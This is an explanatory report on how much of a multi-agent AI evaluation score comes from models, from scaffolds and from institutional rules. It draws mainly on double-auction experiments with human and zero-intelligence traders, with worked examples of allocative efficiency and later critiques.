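# Separating the effects of scaffolds and institutions from model capability in multi-agent AI evaluations

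## Agents, scaffolds, institutions and the double auction

A multi-agent AI evaluation tests AI systems working in a group. Several agents, most now running on large language models, trade in a market, vote on an answer, debate a question or divide up a programming job, and an evaluator scores what the group produces. The score depends on the models, the software that runs each model, and the rules that combine the agents' actions into one result. Economists encountered the same mix of influences decades earlier with human traders, when a simple kind of auction worked much better than theory gave them reason to expect.

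Suppose a group of agents scores 90% on some task. That score alone doesn't show how much the result depends on the agents and how much on the rules. It would help to know how worse agents would score under the same rules and how the same agents would score under worse rules. If agents that guess at random score 85%, the real agents have added five points and the evaluator has mostly measured the rules. If random guessers score 10% and the real agents still score 88% under cruder rules, most of the credit goes to the agents. If random guessers and the real agents under cruder rules both score low, the group needed both good agents and good rules.

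### Models, scaffolds, agents and institutions

In this report, the *base model* is the fully trained language model without any software around it, though many researchers use the term for a model that has not yet had its final rounds of training. The model takes in text and outputs text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it has no memory between calls and can output a request to use a tool but cannot run one.

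A *scaffold* is the software that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when it stops. Hugging Face prefers "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The wide sense, covering both, is the useful one when the aim is to separate the model's effect from that of everything else. An *agent* is then a base model inside a scaffold, and Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together.

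An *institution* is the set of rules by which several agents interact and their actions become a joint result. The term comes from economics. *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (Smith, 2002), Vernon Smith's Nobel lecture, divides a market into three parts. The environment is the values people place on the goods. The institution is the language of messages and the rules for exchanging them and closing a contract. Behaviour is the messages people choose, given the other two. The scheme also applies outside markets. In a vote, the messages are ballots, and the counting rule takes the place of the contract. In a debate, the messages are arguments, and some procedure has to pick the winner.

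When the agents are language models, scaffolds and institutions are both software, so they can be hard to tell apart. A workable test is whether a rule governs what one agent sees and does, which makes it part of the scaffold, or what happens between agents, which makes it part of the institution.

### Who needs to know

Someone choosing a model wants to know what would change if only the model were replaced. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The gap is evidence about the models, at least under those conditions, if both ran in the same scaffold with the same budget and grader. If each ran in its own separately tuned agent, the gap is between two complete systems, and the weaker model may be part of the better system. Strong institutions can also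 make models harder to compare, because where the rules alone would get a group to 85%, a large difference between models may shrink to a point or two.

Someone deploying a system will run all of it, so the score for the whole system is the right number for them, provided they keep the rules the evaluator used. They need to know how much each part contributes only when they want to improve the system or make it cheaper. If the rules account for most of the performance, for example, a smaller model might be enough. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes developers of coding agents who lack this knowledge and can't tell why a composite benchmark score has moved by a few points.

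The person judging whether the agents would be safe under other rules has the hardest job. If a market's software rejects any trade that would ruin the trader, the absence of ruinous trades is not evidence of the agents' restraint, because the software would have blocked any they tried to make. This person needs something close to what Zhu and colleagues call a robustness evaluation, in which the evaluator keeps the agent fixed and varies conditions declared in advance. Zhu and colleagues concede that no finite set of variations establishes robustness in every setting, and they leave extending their argument to safety testing for further study.

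### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. In the continuous form, the market shows the highest bid and the lowest ask so far. A buyer can raise the bid or accept the standing ask, and a seller can lower the ask or accept the standing bid. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, note that most of the world's centralised financial markets work this way, including the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

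A market with four buyers and four sellers can show the arithmetic. Each buyer wants one unit and has a *value*, the most they would pay. Each seller has one unit and a *cost*, the least they would accept. No trader knows another's value or cost. The table ranks buyers from highest value to lowest and sellers from lowest cost to highest.

| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if these two trade |
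|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 2 | $8 | $3 | $5 |
| 3 | $6 | $5 | $1 |
| 4 | $4 | $7 | −$3 |

The *equilibrium price* is the price at which as many people want to buy as want to sell. At $4.50, three buyers want a unit but only two sellers will sell. At $7.50, all four sellers want to sell but only two buyers want to buy. Any price between $5 and $6 matches three buyers with three sellers, so this example uses $5.50. The first three rows give the largest possible gains from trade, $9 + $5 + $1 = $15.

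The buyer and seller in the last row are *extra-marginal traders*. The buyer's value is too low, and the seller's cost too high, for either to trade in the best allocation. Both can still trade if they find willing partners.

*Allocative efficiency* is the share of the possible gains that the traders actually realise:

efficiency = (values of those who bought − costs of those who sold) ÷ largest possible gains

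Prices do not appear in the formula because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The price affects how the two split the gain from a trade but not the size of that gain.

Now suppose the $7 seller asks for $8 early on, and the $10 buyer, who has not yet seen a better offer, accepts. The $8 and $6 buyers then buy from the $1 and $3 sellers. Only the $5 seller and the $4 buyer remain, so trading stops. The three buyers' values add up to $24 and the three sellers' costs to $11, so the gains are $13 and efficiency is 13/15, or 87%. The missing $2 is the difference between the $7 cost of the seller who traded and the $5 cost of the seller who should have traded instead. The buyer in the inefficient trade still gained $2 and the seller $1, and neither could have known from their own card that the trade would reduce the total gains.

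If the $4 buyer had also bought, say from the $1 seller, all eight people could have traded, but efficiency would have dropped to 12/15, or 80%. Missing a trade can lower efficiency only slightly. If the market makes its two best trades but misses the third, efficiency is still 14/15, or 93%.

Price affects efficiency in one way, by determining who can trade without a loss. The $7 seller needs a price of at least $7, well above equilibrium, and the $4 buyer needs a price of $4 or less. If every trade takes place near $5.50, the auction excludes both without anyone having to identify them. Whether real people would bring prices close to $5.50 is an empirical question.

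### Smith's classroom markets

In the first test of the theory, at Harvard in the 1940s, the economist Edward Chamberlin gave students cards with values and costs and had them walk around the room and haggle in pairs. Bergstrom (2002) recounts in *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* that prices differed widely between pairs, and that students made more trades than the theory predicted in 39 of 46 sessions. Chamberlin concluded that economists had assumed buyers and sellers know the equilibrium, when only economists do.

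Smith had taken part in that exercise as a graduate student and thought it a poor test. He reasoned that anyone trying to show that markets miss equilibrium should use the institution most likely to reach it, so that a failure would be informative. He therefore replaced the haggling with the double auction used by stock exchanges and ran the market for several trading "days" in a row with the same cards. The first session took place at Purdue University in January 1956, and Smith later wrote, in a passage that Bergstrom quotes, of "still recovering from the shock" of the result.

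In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) reported ten such experiments, most of them with undergraduates. Each buyer had a card showing a maximum price, each seller had one showing a minimum, and no one saw another person's card. The rules forbade buying above the maximum or selling below the minimum. During a round of five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an ask to the room. Anyone on the other side could accept it, and the pair then dropped out until the next round. Traders earned imaginary profits rather than cash.

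Later researchers reuse test 1, a session with 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium is six trades at $2.00. Smith measured *price dispersion* as the standard deviation of trading prices around the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price dispersion | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
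| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Number of trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Prices were typically 24 cents from equilibrium in the first round and 7 cents in the last. Struski and colleagues use these figures as the human benchmark for traders built on language models, which have so far converged less well.

They give no efficiency for the human session, and Smith did not calculate one, but the counts of who traded put limits on it. The largest possible gains were $7.50. Round 5 had six trades and no extra-marginal traders, so the allocation was the best possible and efficiency was 100%. In round 4, one extra-marginal buyer and one extra-marginal seller traded. Because the cards were 25 cents apart, this reduced the total gains by at least 50 cents, so efficiency was at most 93%. The first three rounds each had five trades, which left out one buyer and one seller who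 belonged in the best allocation. Depending on who they were, efficiency was between 67% and 100%.

Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of Smith's ten experiments. One exception was a market in which every seller had the same cost, $3.10, and prices settled about 20 cents above equilibrium. The other was test 8, which had altered rules.

### Traders or rules?

At the time, Smith was inclined to give the traders at least part of the credit, and could imagine a real market reaching equilibrium only through some kind of learning from one round to the next. The experiments gave evidence for this view. Dispersion fell as people gained experience. A graduate class in economic theory had the lowest dispersion, under 1% by the third round, although the class also had different cards. And when Smith reran the $3.10 market under the same auction rules but with real money at stake to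 motivate the traders, the 20-cent gap disappeared by the second round.

The argument that market rules matter starts with Chamberlin's students, who held the same sort of cards as Smith's and were presumably no less able. But Smith had added repetition as well as the auction, and either could explain the improvement. Test 8 is a cleaner comparison. For four rounds only sellers could call out prices, and the average price fell to $2.12, below the equilibrium of $2.25. Smith then let buyers call out prices too, keeping the same people and cards, and the average in the next round was $2.23. However, the dispersion of prices hardly changed, and the test covered only one group over two further rounds. Bergstrom reports that in experiments Smith published in 1964, prices in one-sided markets favoured the side that could not call them out, but these markets were as efficient as double auctions.

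Forty years later, Smith could list how little the auction seems to require of traders. Three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough in a wide range of settings, each may know only their own value or cost, and they need not be systematic or economically sophisticated. This meant that "we do not understand why markets work as they do". Smith called efficiency a joint product of the institution's rules and the agents' behaviour, which is surely right but doesn't establish how much each contributes. Every trader in the 1962 classrooms was a person who could think and learn, so comparing them could not show how the auction would work with traders who could do neither. In 1993 two economists tested this with computer programs that bid at random.

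## Random traders in the double auction

The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. The press and most investigators had blamed trading programs for the crash, but Sunder doubted this because programs that imitated human traders should produce similar results, only faster. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that twelve students, most of them studying for an MBA, first traded by keyboard in a double auction, six as buyers and six as sellers. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. These programs had little in common with each other or with how the students had traded, yet their prices also moved into the predicted range, though with more volatility.

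The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote one in a single line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The traders stored no earlier prices and did not try to increase their profits. In a market of twelve copies, prices varied more than in either student market but still came close to equilibrium. The copies also realised about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as when the students traded themselves.

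Gode and Sunder were convinced that their software had a bug. They spent months looking and found many, but none that changed the result. When they presented the result at a conference, audience members suggested that it might depend on the values and costs they had chosen, so they ran more markets.

### Three populations in five markets

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied graduate business students and two kinds of random trading program. An *unconstrained* zero-intelligence trader picks any price from 1 to 200 with equal probability, so a buyer with a value of 50 may bid 150 and lose as much as 100 on the trade. A *constrained* zero-intelligence trader also picks at random, but a buyer never bids above its value and a seller never asks below its cost. Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*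 that Gode and Sunder compared the students with the constrained programs to find the effect of strategy, and the two kinds of program with each other to find the effect of the market. The second comparison isolates the market's effect only if the ban on losses is part of the market, which Gjerstad and Shachat deny in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*.

Each population traded under five sets of values and costs, with twelve traders split evenly between buyers and sellers (at least one student session had an extra buyer). The software picked programs at random to make offers. When a bid and an ask crossed, the trade took place at the price of the earlier offer. Each trade cancelled all remaining offers, so traders had to submit new ones. Traders with several units had to trade the most profitable one first. A trading period lasted four minutes for the students and 30 seconds for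 the programs.

Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the average efficiency for each population.

| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained random programs | 78.3% |
| Constrained random programs | 98.7% |
| Business students | 97.6% |

Adding the no-loss constraint raised efficiency by 20.4 points, and replacing the constrained programs with people lowered it by 1.1. The second difference is small and averaged over only five markets, so it is weak evidence that people trade worse than the constrained programs. Because those programs had left only 1.3 points to gain, the results are good evidence that human intelligence contributed little to efficiency in these markets.

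An institution's *floor* is the score it reaches with random or trivial agents. In these markets, the floor was 78.3% when the random agents could trade at a loss and 98.7% when they could not. Anyone who reports a floor therefore has to say exactly what the random agents could do.

The three populations differed more clearly in their prices than in their efficiency. Duffy describes one market with an equilibrium price of 80 and 24 trades in equilibrium. The unconstrained programs' prices were extremely volatile and showed no sign of converging. The constrained programs' prices varied widely at the start of each period and less towards the end. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs can make a wider range of offers and tend to trade early. Once they have left, the remaining buyers can't bid very high and the remaining sellers can't ask very low, so the last trades must happen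 near the equilibrium price. The values and costs are restored in the next period, and prices vary widely again.

Gode and Sunder also measured the gap between each trader's profit and what that trader would have earned in equilibrium. Ladley reports that this gap was significantly larger for the unconstrained programs than for the other two populations. It showed a weak tendency to shrink from period to period among the students, who could carry what they learned from one period into the next, but not among the programs. Memory or strategy must therefore explain the improvement, although neither seems to have mattered much for efficiency.

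### The market as a partial substitute for rationality

Gode and Sunder called the market a partial substitute for individual rationality in their subtitle. They concluded that a double auction's allocative efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or ability to learn. In a passage that Duffy quotes, they described the effect of human motives and abilities as "a second-order magnitude at best". They used programs that traded at random to see how much of the efficiency would remain without strategy, and did not suggest that people trade this way.

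The idea of random choice within limits came from the economist Gary Becker, who asked in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) what would happen if consumers chose at random among the things they could afford. Suppose a shopper with $12 buys a random number of apples. At $1 each, the shopper can buy anything from none to twelve, and buys six on average. At $2 each, the shopper can buy at most six, and the average falls to three. Demand falls as the price rises, as in standard economic theory, although the shopper never thought about the price. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

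Becker did not examine market rules. Sunder explains that Becker assumed the standard textbook process, in which an imaginary auctioneer adjusts the price until supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder put Becker's random choosers into the double auction that Smith used in 1962, where the traders have to find the price themselves.

Gode and Sunder's experiment supports the claim that traders don't need much intelligence to reach good allocations. It gives weaker support to the claim that the double auction produced those allocations, because all three populations used the same auction. The only rule-like difference between them was the ban on losses. A critic could still argue, as people did at the conference, that the values and costs made good allocations so easy to reach that almost any institution would have done well. To answer this, Gode and Sunder needed to work out why random offers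 led to good allocations, and then change the rules one at a time.

### How random offers find good trades

A market can lose gains from trade in three ways, each with a different remedy: people trade at a loss, two people who could both gain fail to agree on a price, or extra-marginal traders displace others who should have traded. Sunder attributes this classification to Gode and Sunder's later papers.

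The earlier market illustrates what the ban on losses does. It had four buyers, with values from $10 down to $4, and four sellers, with costs from $1 up to $7. Unconstrained traders will accept any price, so given enough time, all eight trade, and efficiency is 80% regardless of who trades with whom.

With unconstrained traders, efficiency depends heavily on how bad the extra-marginal trades are. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) gives two examples in which every possible unit trades. Efficiency would be 88% in a market that Smith and Arlington Williams had used with human traders, and 56% with more extra-marginal units. The 78.3% average from 1993 probably depends at least as much on the five sets of values and costs as on the auction.

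Constrained traders stop earlier, after the three best pairs have traded. The $4 buyer never bids above $4 and the $7 seller never asks below $7, so they can't make the trade that would reduce the total surplus by $3.

But the constraint alone can't guarantee a good result. Tubaro gives an example with buyers' values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers' costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If each buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, everybody trades and nobody loses money. The total gain is 5, but the best allocation would produce 15, so efficiency is 33%.

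Random bidding makes such a bad sequence unlikely. Suppose no one in the market with four buyers and four sellers can ask more than $10. If the $10 buyer and the $1 seller each make one random offer, their offers cross 45% of the time. The chance falls to 15% for the $10 buyer and the $7 seller, and to less than 2% for the $6 buyer and the $5 seller, because that buyer has to bid above $5 and that seller has to ask below $6. Pairs with a lot to gain therefore tend to agree quickly, while pairs with little to gain may need dozens of attempts. If time runs out, the missed trades are usually the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

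The double auction strengthens this tendency by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask. A $10 buyer bidding at random will outbid a $4 buyer 80% of the time, compared with 50% if both were unconstrained. The constraint makes a trader's offers carry some information about value or cost, and the auction uses that information to choose who trades.

### One buyer and one seller

Repeated offers deal with the failure to agree. In the smallest case, one buyer has a value of 1 and one seller has a cost of 0, so they should always trade, for a gain of 1. Each names a random price between 0 and 1, and they trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. The bid and the ask are equally likely to be the higher number, so with only one round they trade half the time and expected efficiency is 50%.

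If they fail, they can draw new numbers and try again. The chance that they fail n times in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, so after n rounds

expected efficiency = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

This gives 75% after two rounds, 87.5% after three and 99.2% after seven. The traders' ability does not change between rounds, so an evaluator who compared a one-round auction with a seven-round auction would find a 49-point difference due entirely to the number of attempts the rules allow.

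Repetition works here because a failed round does no harm and a successful round can only produce the right trade. When several buyers compete for the unit, more rounds also give the wrong buyer more chances to get it.

### The 75% bound

Now suppose the seller still has one unit, at a cost of 0, but there are many buyers. One values the unit at 1. The others are extra-marginal and value it at b, which is between 0 and 1. In a *sealed-bid auction*, each buyer submits one bid without seeing the others, and the seller accepts the highest bid, however low it is. Each buyer bids a random number between 0 and their own value.

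If there are very many extra-marginal buyers, at least one of them will almost certainly bid very close to b. The buyer with a value of 1 then wins only by bidding more than b, which happens with probability 1 − b. The probability of displacement is therefore b. When it happens, a buyer who values the unit at b gets it in place of a buyer who values it at 1, and the market loses 1 − b. So

expected loss = b × (1 − b)

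This is largest when b = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so expected efficiency never falls below 75%, regardless of the number of extra-marginal buyers or the value they share.

Without an auction, the seller might give the unit to a buyer chosen at random. If there were very many extra-marginal buyers, one of them would almost certainly get it, and efficiency would be b.

| Extra-marginal value (b) | Chance of displacement in the auction | Loss if it happens | Efficiency when the highest bid wins | Efficiency with random allocation |
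|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.90 | 91% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 81% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.25 | 81% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.10 | 91% | 90% |

The auction keeps efficiency high because it makes the most harmful mistakes the least likely. Buyers with very low values can't bid high enough to win often. Buyers with values close to 1 win often, but little efficiency is lost when they do. Sunder points out that this trade-off between how likely a mistake is and how much efficiency it loses exists only at the level of the market, not in any individual trader's decisions.

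The table also shows how much the value of a rule depends on the agents and their circumstances. Letting the highest bid win adds 81 points of efficiency when b is 0.10, but only one point when b is 0.90. An evaluator who tested the rule only at 0.90 would conclude that it hardly mattered.

The bound assumes an unlimited supply of extra-marginal buyers. If there are only n of them, their highest bid averages b × n/(n + 1), which is also the probability that it beats a random bid between 0 and 1. At b = 1/2, efficiency falls to 87.5% with one extra-marginal buyer and to 77.5% with nine. Under random allocation the probability of displacement would be n/(n + 1), so letting the highest bid win multiplies that probability by b.

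### Credit for each rule

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder used random traders to compare market rules. This appears to be the first attempt to attribute a market's efficiency to its individual rules. They assumed throughout that traders can refuse an offer and know enough to avoid losses, then examined how each additional rule affects displacement. Sunder summarises the results, including the lowest possible expected efficiency under some of the rules.

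| Rule | What it adds | Worst-case efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None (random allocation) | Any buyer may get the unit, whatever it is worth to them | 0% |
| Binding offers | Traders must honour their bids and asks, so no one can win with a high bid and then refuse to pay | No separate figure |
| Price priority | Higher bids and lower asks come first, which favours buyers with high values and sellers with low costs | 75%, together with binding offers |
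| Two-sided bidding | A bid from an extra-marginal buyer must beat the right seller's ask as well as the right buyer's bid | 81% |
| Collecting offers before matching | An extra-marginal buyer can't get the unit simply by bidding first | No separate figure |
| Public quotes | The right traders can see the offers they need to beat, and outbid or undercut extra-marginal traders sooner | No separate figure |

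The 0% in the top row applies when there are very many extra-marginal buyers who hardly value the good. If there are also extra-marginal sellers, random allocation can produce less total surplus than no trade, which makes efficiency negative.

The 81% figure is for a synchronised double auction, in which everyone submits an offer before the market matches the highest bid with the lowest ask. Gode and Sunder chose this version because it simplified the mathematics. Their 1993 markets were continuous and matched offers as they arrived. Sunder says this makes displacement more likely.

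By this accounting, binding offers and price priority together raise the worst case by 75 points, and two-sided bidding adds another six. These figures depend on the order in which the rules are added. The 75% bound already assumes that the seller collects all the bids before choosing the highest. If the unit went to the first bidder, there would be no bids to compare, and Sunder confirms that displacement would be exactly as likely as under random allocation. Much of the gain that the table attributes to price priority could therefore be attributed to collecting offers. Because the two rules depend on each other, any division of the 75 points between them is partly a matter of convention.

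Sunder notes that continuous auctions find prices faster than auctions that collect offers first, which may be why some markets prefer them. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) describes the same choice between a clearing house, which collects all the offers and then sets one price, and a continuous auction, which can process many trades quickly but lets extra-marginal traders make deals. In a clearing house, if one trader gets a deal, so does everyone with a more competitive offer. But random traders' offers are an imperfect guide to their values, so a buyer with a high value who happens to bid low can still lose to a buyer with a lower value.

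The worst cases are far below the 98.7% that constrained programs averaged in 1993. Part of the difference is that the worst cases assume an unlimited number of extra-marginal traders with the most damaging values possible, and real sets of values and costs usually lower efficiency less. Another part may come from a rule missing from the table, which required the 1993 traders to trade their most profitable units first. Gode and Sunder (2003) explain that when traders hold several units under this rule, few extra-marginal units are on offer early in the period, leaving little opportunity for displacement. Efficiency fell when they gave each unit to a separate trader while keeping total supply and demand the same, and it fell further when they added more extra-marginal traders. Duffy also thinks the rule was important to the 1993 results, and notes that it isn't a standard double auction rule.

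Resale is another rule that could change the result. Suppose a seller has a cost of $7 and two buyers have values of $19 and $13. If the $13 buyer gets the unit, the gain is $6 instead of a possible $12, so efficiency is 50%. If that buyer could resell the unit to the $19 buyer, efficiency would return to 100%. Gode and Sunder banned resale because it is often impractical, as with services and perishable goods, and because given enough time it would make every market fully efficient. If an evaluator allowed resale, the other rules would have little effect on final efficiency.

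### What changes when only the rules change

People usually change their behaviour when the rules change, so comparing human markets under two sets of rules mixes the direct effect of the rules with the effect of the changed behaviour. Random traders don't respond to rules, so any difference in the outcome has to come from the rules themselves. Gode and Sunder's 2003 paper used random traders to explain a puzzle about price ceilings.

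In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, because no one needs to trade at a price that high. In experiments with people, such ceilings lowered prices anyway, at least until the market had settled. The experimenters suspected that traders were changing their strategies, with buyers bidding lower because the ceiling forced sellers to start with lower asks. Gode and Sunder ran the same market with constrained random traders who ignored the ceiling, and had the market reject any offer above it. The equilibrium price was 46.5 and the ceiling was 47. The average price fell from 46.5 without the ceiling to 45.01 with it.

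A market with one buyer, whose value is 1, and one seller, whose cost is 0, shows why. Without a ceiling, they trade at an average price of 0.5. A ceiling of 0.8 removes the trades at higher prices and leaves the rest, so the average falls to 0.4 without either trader changing strategy.

Random traders reproduced five of the seven effects that experimenters had found with people. The two they did not reproduce were persistent differences in bargaining ability between buyers and sellers, and a brief jump in prices above a price ceiling after its removal. Random traders could not have produced either, because they were all equally bad at bargaining and had no memory of the ceiling. Ladley explains that if an effect does not appear with random traders, the market mechanism can't be its only cause.

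Random traders can show that the rules are sufficient to produce an effect, but people may still produce it in some other way. Sellers in the human experiments may well have lowered their asks for strategic reasons, even though prices would have fallen anyway. Gode and Sunder treat random traders and fully strategic traders as two benchmarks, with human behaviour somewhere between them. This is a weaker claim than saying that strategy has no effect.

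### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

This is harder to test outside the laboratory. An experimenter assigns the values and costs, so they can calculate efficiency exactly, but no one knows what each buyer on a stock exchange would have been willing to pay. Tubaro notes that some researchers instead tested whether zero-intelligence models could predict observed behaviour in financial markets.

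One such test used data on eleven stocks from the London Stock Exchange. In the model, agents place orders at random in a continuous double auction, and the rates at which orders arrive determine how the market behaves. The researchers used it to predict how stocks differ in their *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, and their *price diffusion rate*, which measures how quickly the price wanders from where it started. With only one free parameter, the model explained 96% of the variance in the spread and 76% in the diffusion rate.

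These are impressive figures for a model without any strategy, and they suggest that the conclusion about institutions isn't limited to markets with a dozen traders. But they concern spreads and volatility, so they aren't evidence that the London market allocated shares efficiently. The model also takes the order rates as inputs, but on a real exchange they come from people and firms with reasons for trading. The auction's rules seem to explain most of how a given flow of orders becomes a spread, while the traders' strategies may still explain why that flow differs between stocks.

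## Markets in which random traders fail

Gode and Sunder's critics accept that random traders did well in the 1993 markets. They dispute whether the ban on losses was a market rule, whether prices converged, and whether the same traders would do well in other markets.

### Is the ban on losses a market rule?

In Gode and Sunder's 1993 study, random traders realised 78% of the possible gains, while random traders banned from trading at a loss realised 99%. The ban was the only difference between the two groups. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and treated it as discipline imposed by the market, so they attributed the whole improvement to the market. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the improvement should be attributed to the traders.

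A real budget constraint depends on how much money a buyer has. Market organisers have good reason to reject a $12 bid from someone who brought $10, because that person couldn't pay. But if the good is worth only $4 to this buyer, they could afford a $9 bid and still lose $5 on the trade. To rule out such losses, organisers would have to make sure that no buyer brought more money than the good was worth to them. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer and have no reason to care. To enforce the rule, organisers would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate money, and a buyer could still get round it by lying.

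The budget interpretation works even less well when a buyer wants several units. Someone who values a first unit at $10 and a second at $6 would have a $16 budget and could bid $15 for the first unit, as an unconstrained trader might. To prevent losses, the limit has to apply to each unit separately, which makes sense only as a rule that buyers follow for their own benefit. Economists call this rule *individual rationality*, meaning that people attempt only trades that leave them no worse off.

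Sunder defends the condition as undemanding, calling it "certainly far short of maximization" and almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets impose to ensure traders can settle their debts. But Sunder also says that the freedom to refuse an offer doesn't help buyers who don't know that they shouldn't pay more than a good is worth to them, and so assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". This concedes much of the objection, since judgment is a property of traders.

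Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about where the constraint comes from in an ordinary market, and Sunder seems right about how weak it is. A market that expelled people who couldn't pay would eventually remove a buyer who kept overbidding, but only after the bad trades had gone through. In a laboratory, however, the experimenter assigns the values and can have the software reject any bid above them. Smith's 1962 rules forbade such trades. The same ban can therefore be part of the institution in one market and part of the traders in another, depending on who enforces it.

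However, Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they conclude that individual rationality is sufficient for an efficient allocation. They cite a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, in which people propose random trades that wouldn't make them worse off and, in finite time, reach an allocation that can't be improved for anyone without harming someone else. But Brewer, Huang and colleagues note in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (1999) that Gode and Sunder's markets, unlike this process, don't allow resale. Without resale, a trade that gives the good to the wrong buyer is permanent, which is how efficiency could be only 33% in Tubaro's example although nobody lost money. The efficiency of Gode and Sunder's markets is therefore also partly due to the auction's priority for high bids and low asks.

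### Do the prices converge?

Gjerstad and Shachat also measured how much prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 in 150 simulated periods with constrained random traders, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. The human figure comes from periods 6 to 15 of each session, excluding the early periods, when people had the most to learn. A similar warm-up would not have helped the random traders, because they store no information from earlier periods.

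A program that learned a little did about as well as people, with a median of 1.74. Its sellers use recent bids, asks and trades to estimate the chance that a buyer will accept each possible ask, then choose the ask with the highest expected profit. For example, a seller with a cost of $5 might estimate an 80% chance of selling at $7 and a 30% chance at $9. The expected profits are $1.60 and $1.20, so the seller asks $7. Buyers choose their bids in a similar way.

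Part of the disagreement is about what "convergence" means. Gode and Sunder meant that prices end each period close to equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat mean what Smith observed, that after a few periods nearly all trades take place close to equilibrium. In their example, a wheat contract on a grain exchange sells for $624 just after opening, then $371, then $736, and finally $514, near the equilibrium price, and the same thing happens the next day. It would be odd to say that this price had converged. Sunder now claims, more modestly, that the random model fits early trading, that equilibrium theory describes where prices eventually go, and that the two together may explain markets better than either alone.

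A market can be highly efficient even when prices fluctuate wildly, because a price only divides the gain from a trade between buyer and seller. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions* by changing the pricing rule. The usual rule set each trade's price halfway between the bid and the ask. The new rule set it at the average of the last four matched bids and asks.

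| Traders | Pricing rule | Efficiency | Price dispersion (Smith's measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained random | Usual | 95.7% | 15.6 |
| Constrained random | New | 95.7% | 12.2 |
| Learning | Usual | 99.2% | 4.2 |
| Learning | New | 99.2% | 4.0 |

The new rule made random traders' prices steadier and left their efficiency unchanged, so an institution needs a separate floor for each measure. Under the usual rule, random traders came within four points of the learning traders' efficiency, but their price dispersion was almost four times as high.

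Niu and colleagues then added a rule that set a minimum standard for new offers. It reduced the random traders' price dispersion to 6.0 and lowered their efficiency by only two points. Under the same two rules, the learning traders' average efficiency fell from 99.2% to 83.5%, a loss that tests on random traders alone would not have shown.

### Lopsided supply and demand

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) found that random traders' average price is close to equilibrium only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, with one curve rising about as steeply as the other falls. According to Niu and Parsons, they agreed that the market mechanism plays a major role in efficiency.

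Random traders fail in some markets because, as *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explains, trades happen only where the range of bids overlaps the range of asks. The average trading price matches the equilibrium price only if likely trading prices are spread evenly around it, so that those that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

The clearest case is a market where every seller has the same cost, say $5, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should bring the price down to $5. But a constrained random seller never asks less than $5 and nearly always asks more, so every error is upward. Suppose no one can ask more than $10, and one seller and a buyer who values the good at $10 keep making random offers until a bid meets an ask. If they trade at the midpoint, the average price is $7.50. Having more sellers make asks would reduce the gap but not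 eliminate it.

Cliff and Bruten used the probabilities of different bids and asks to calculate in advance how far average prices would be from the equilibrium price. They concluded that Gode and Sunder's results were artefacts of the particular markets tested, which seems correct for average prices.

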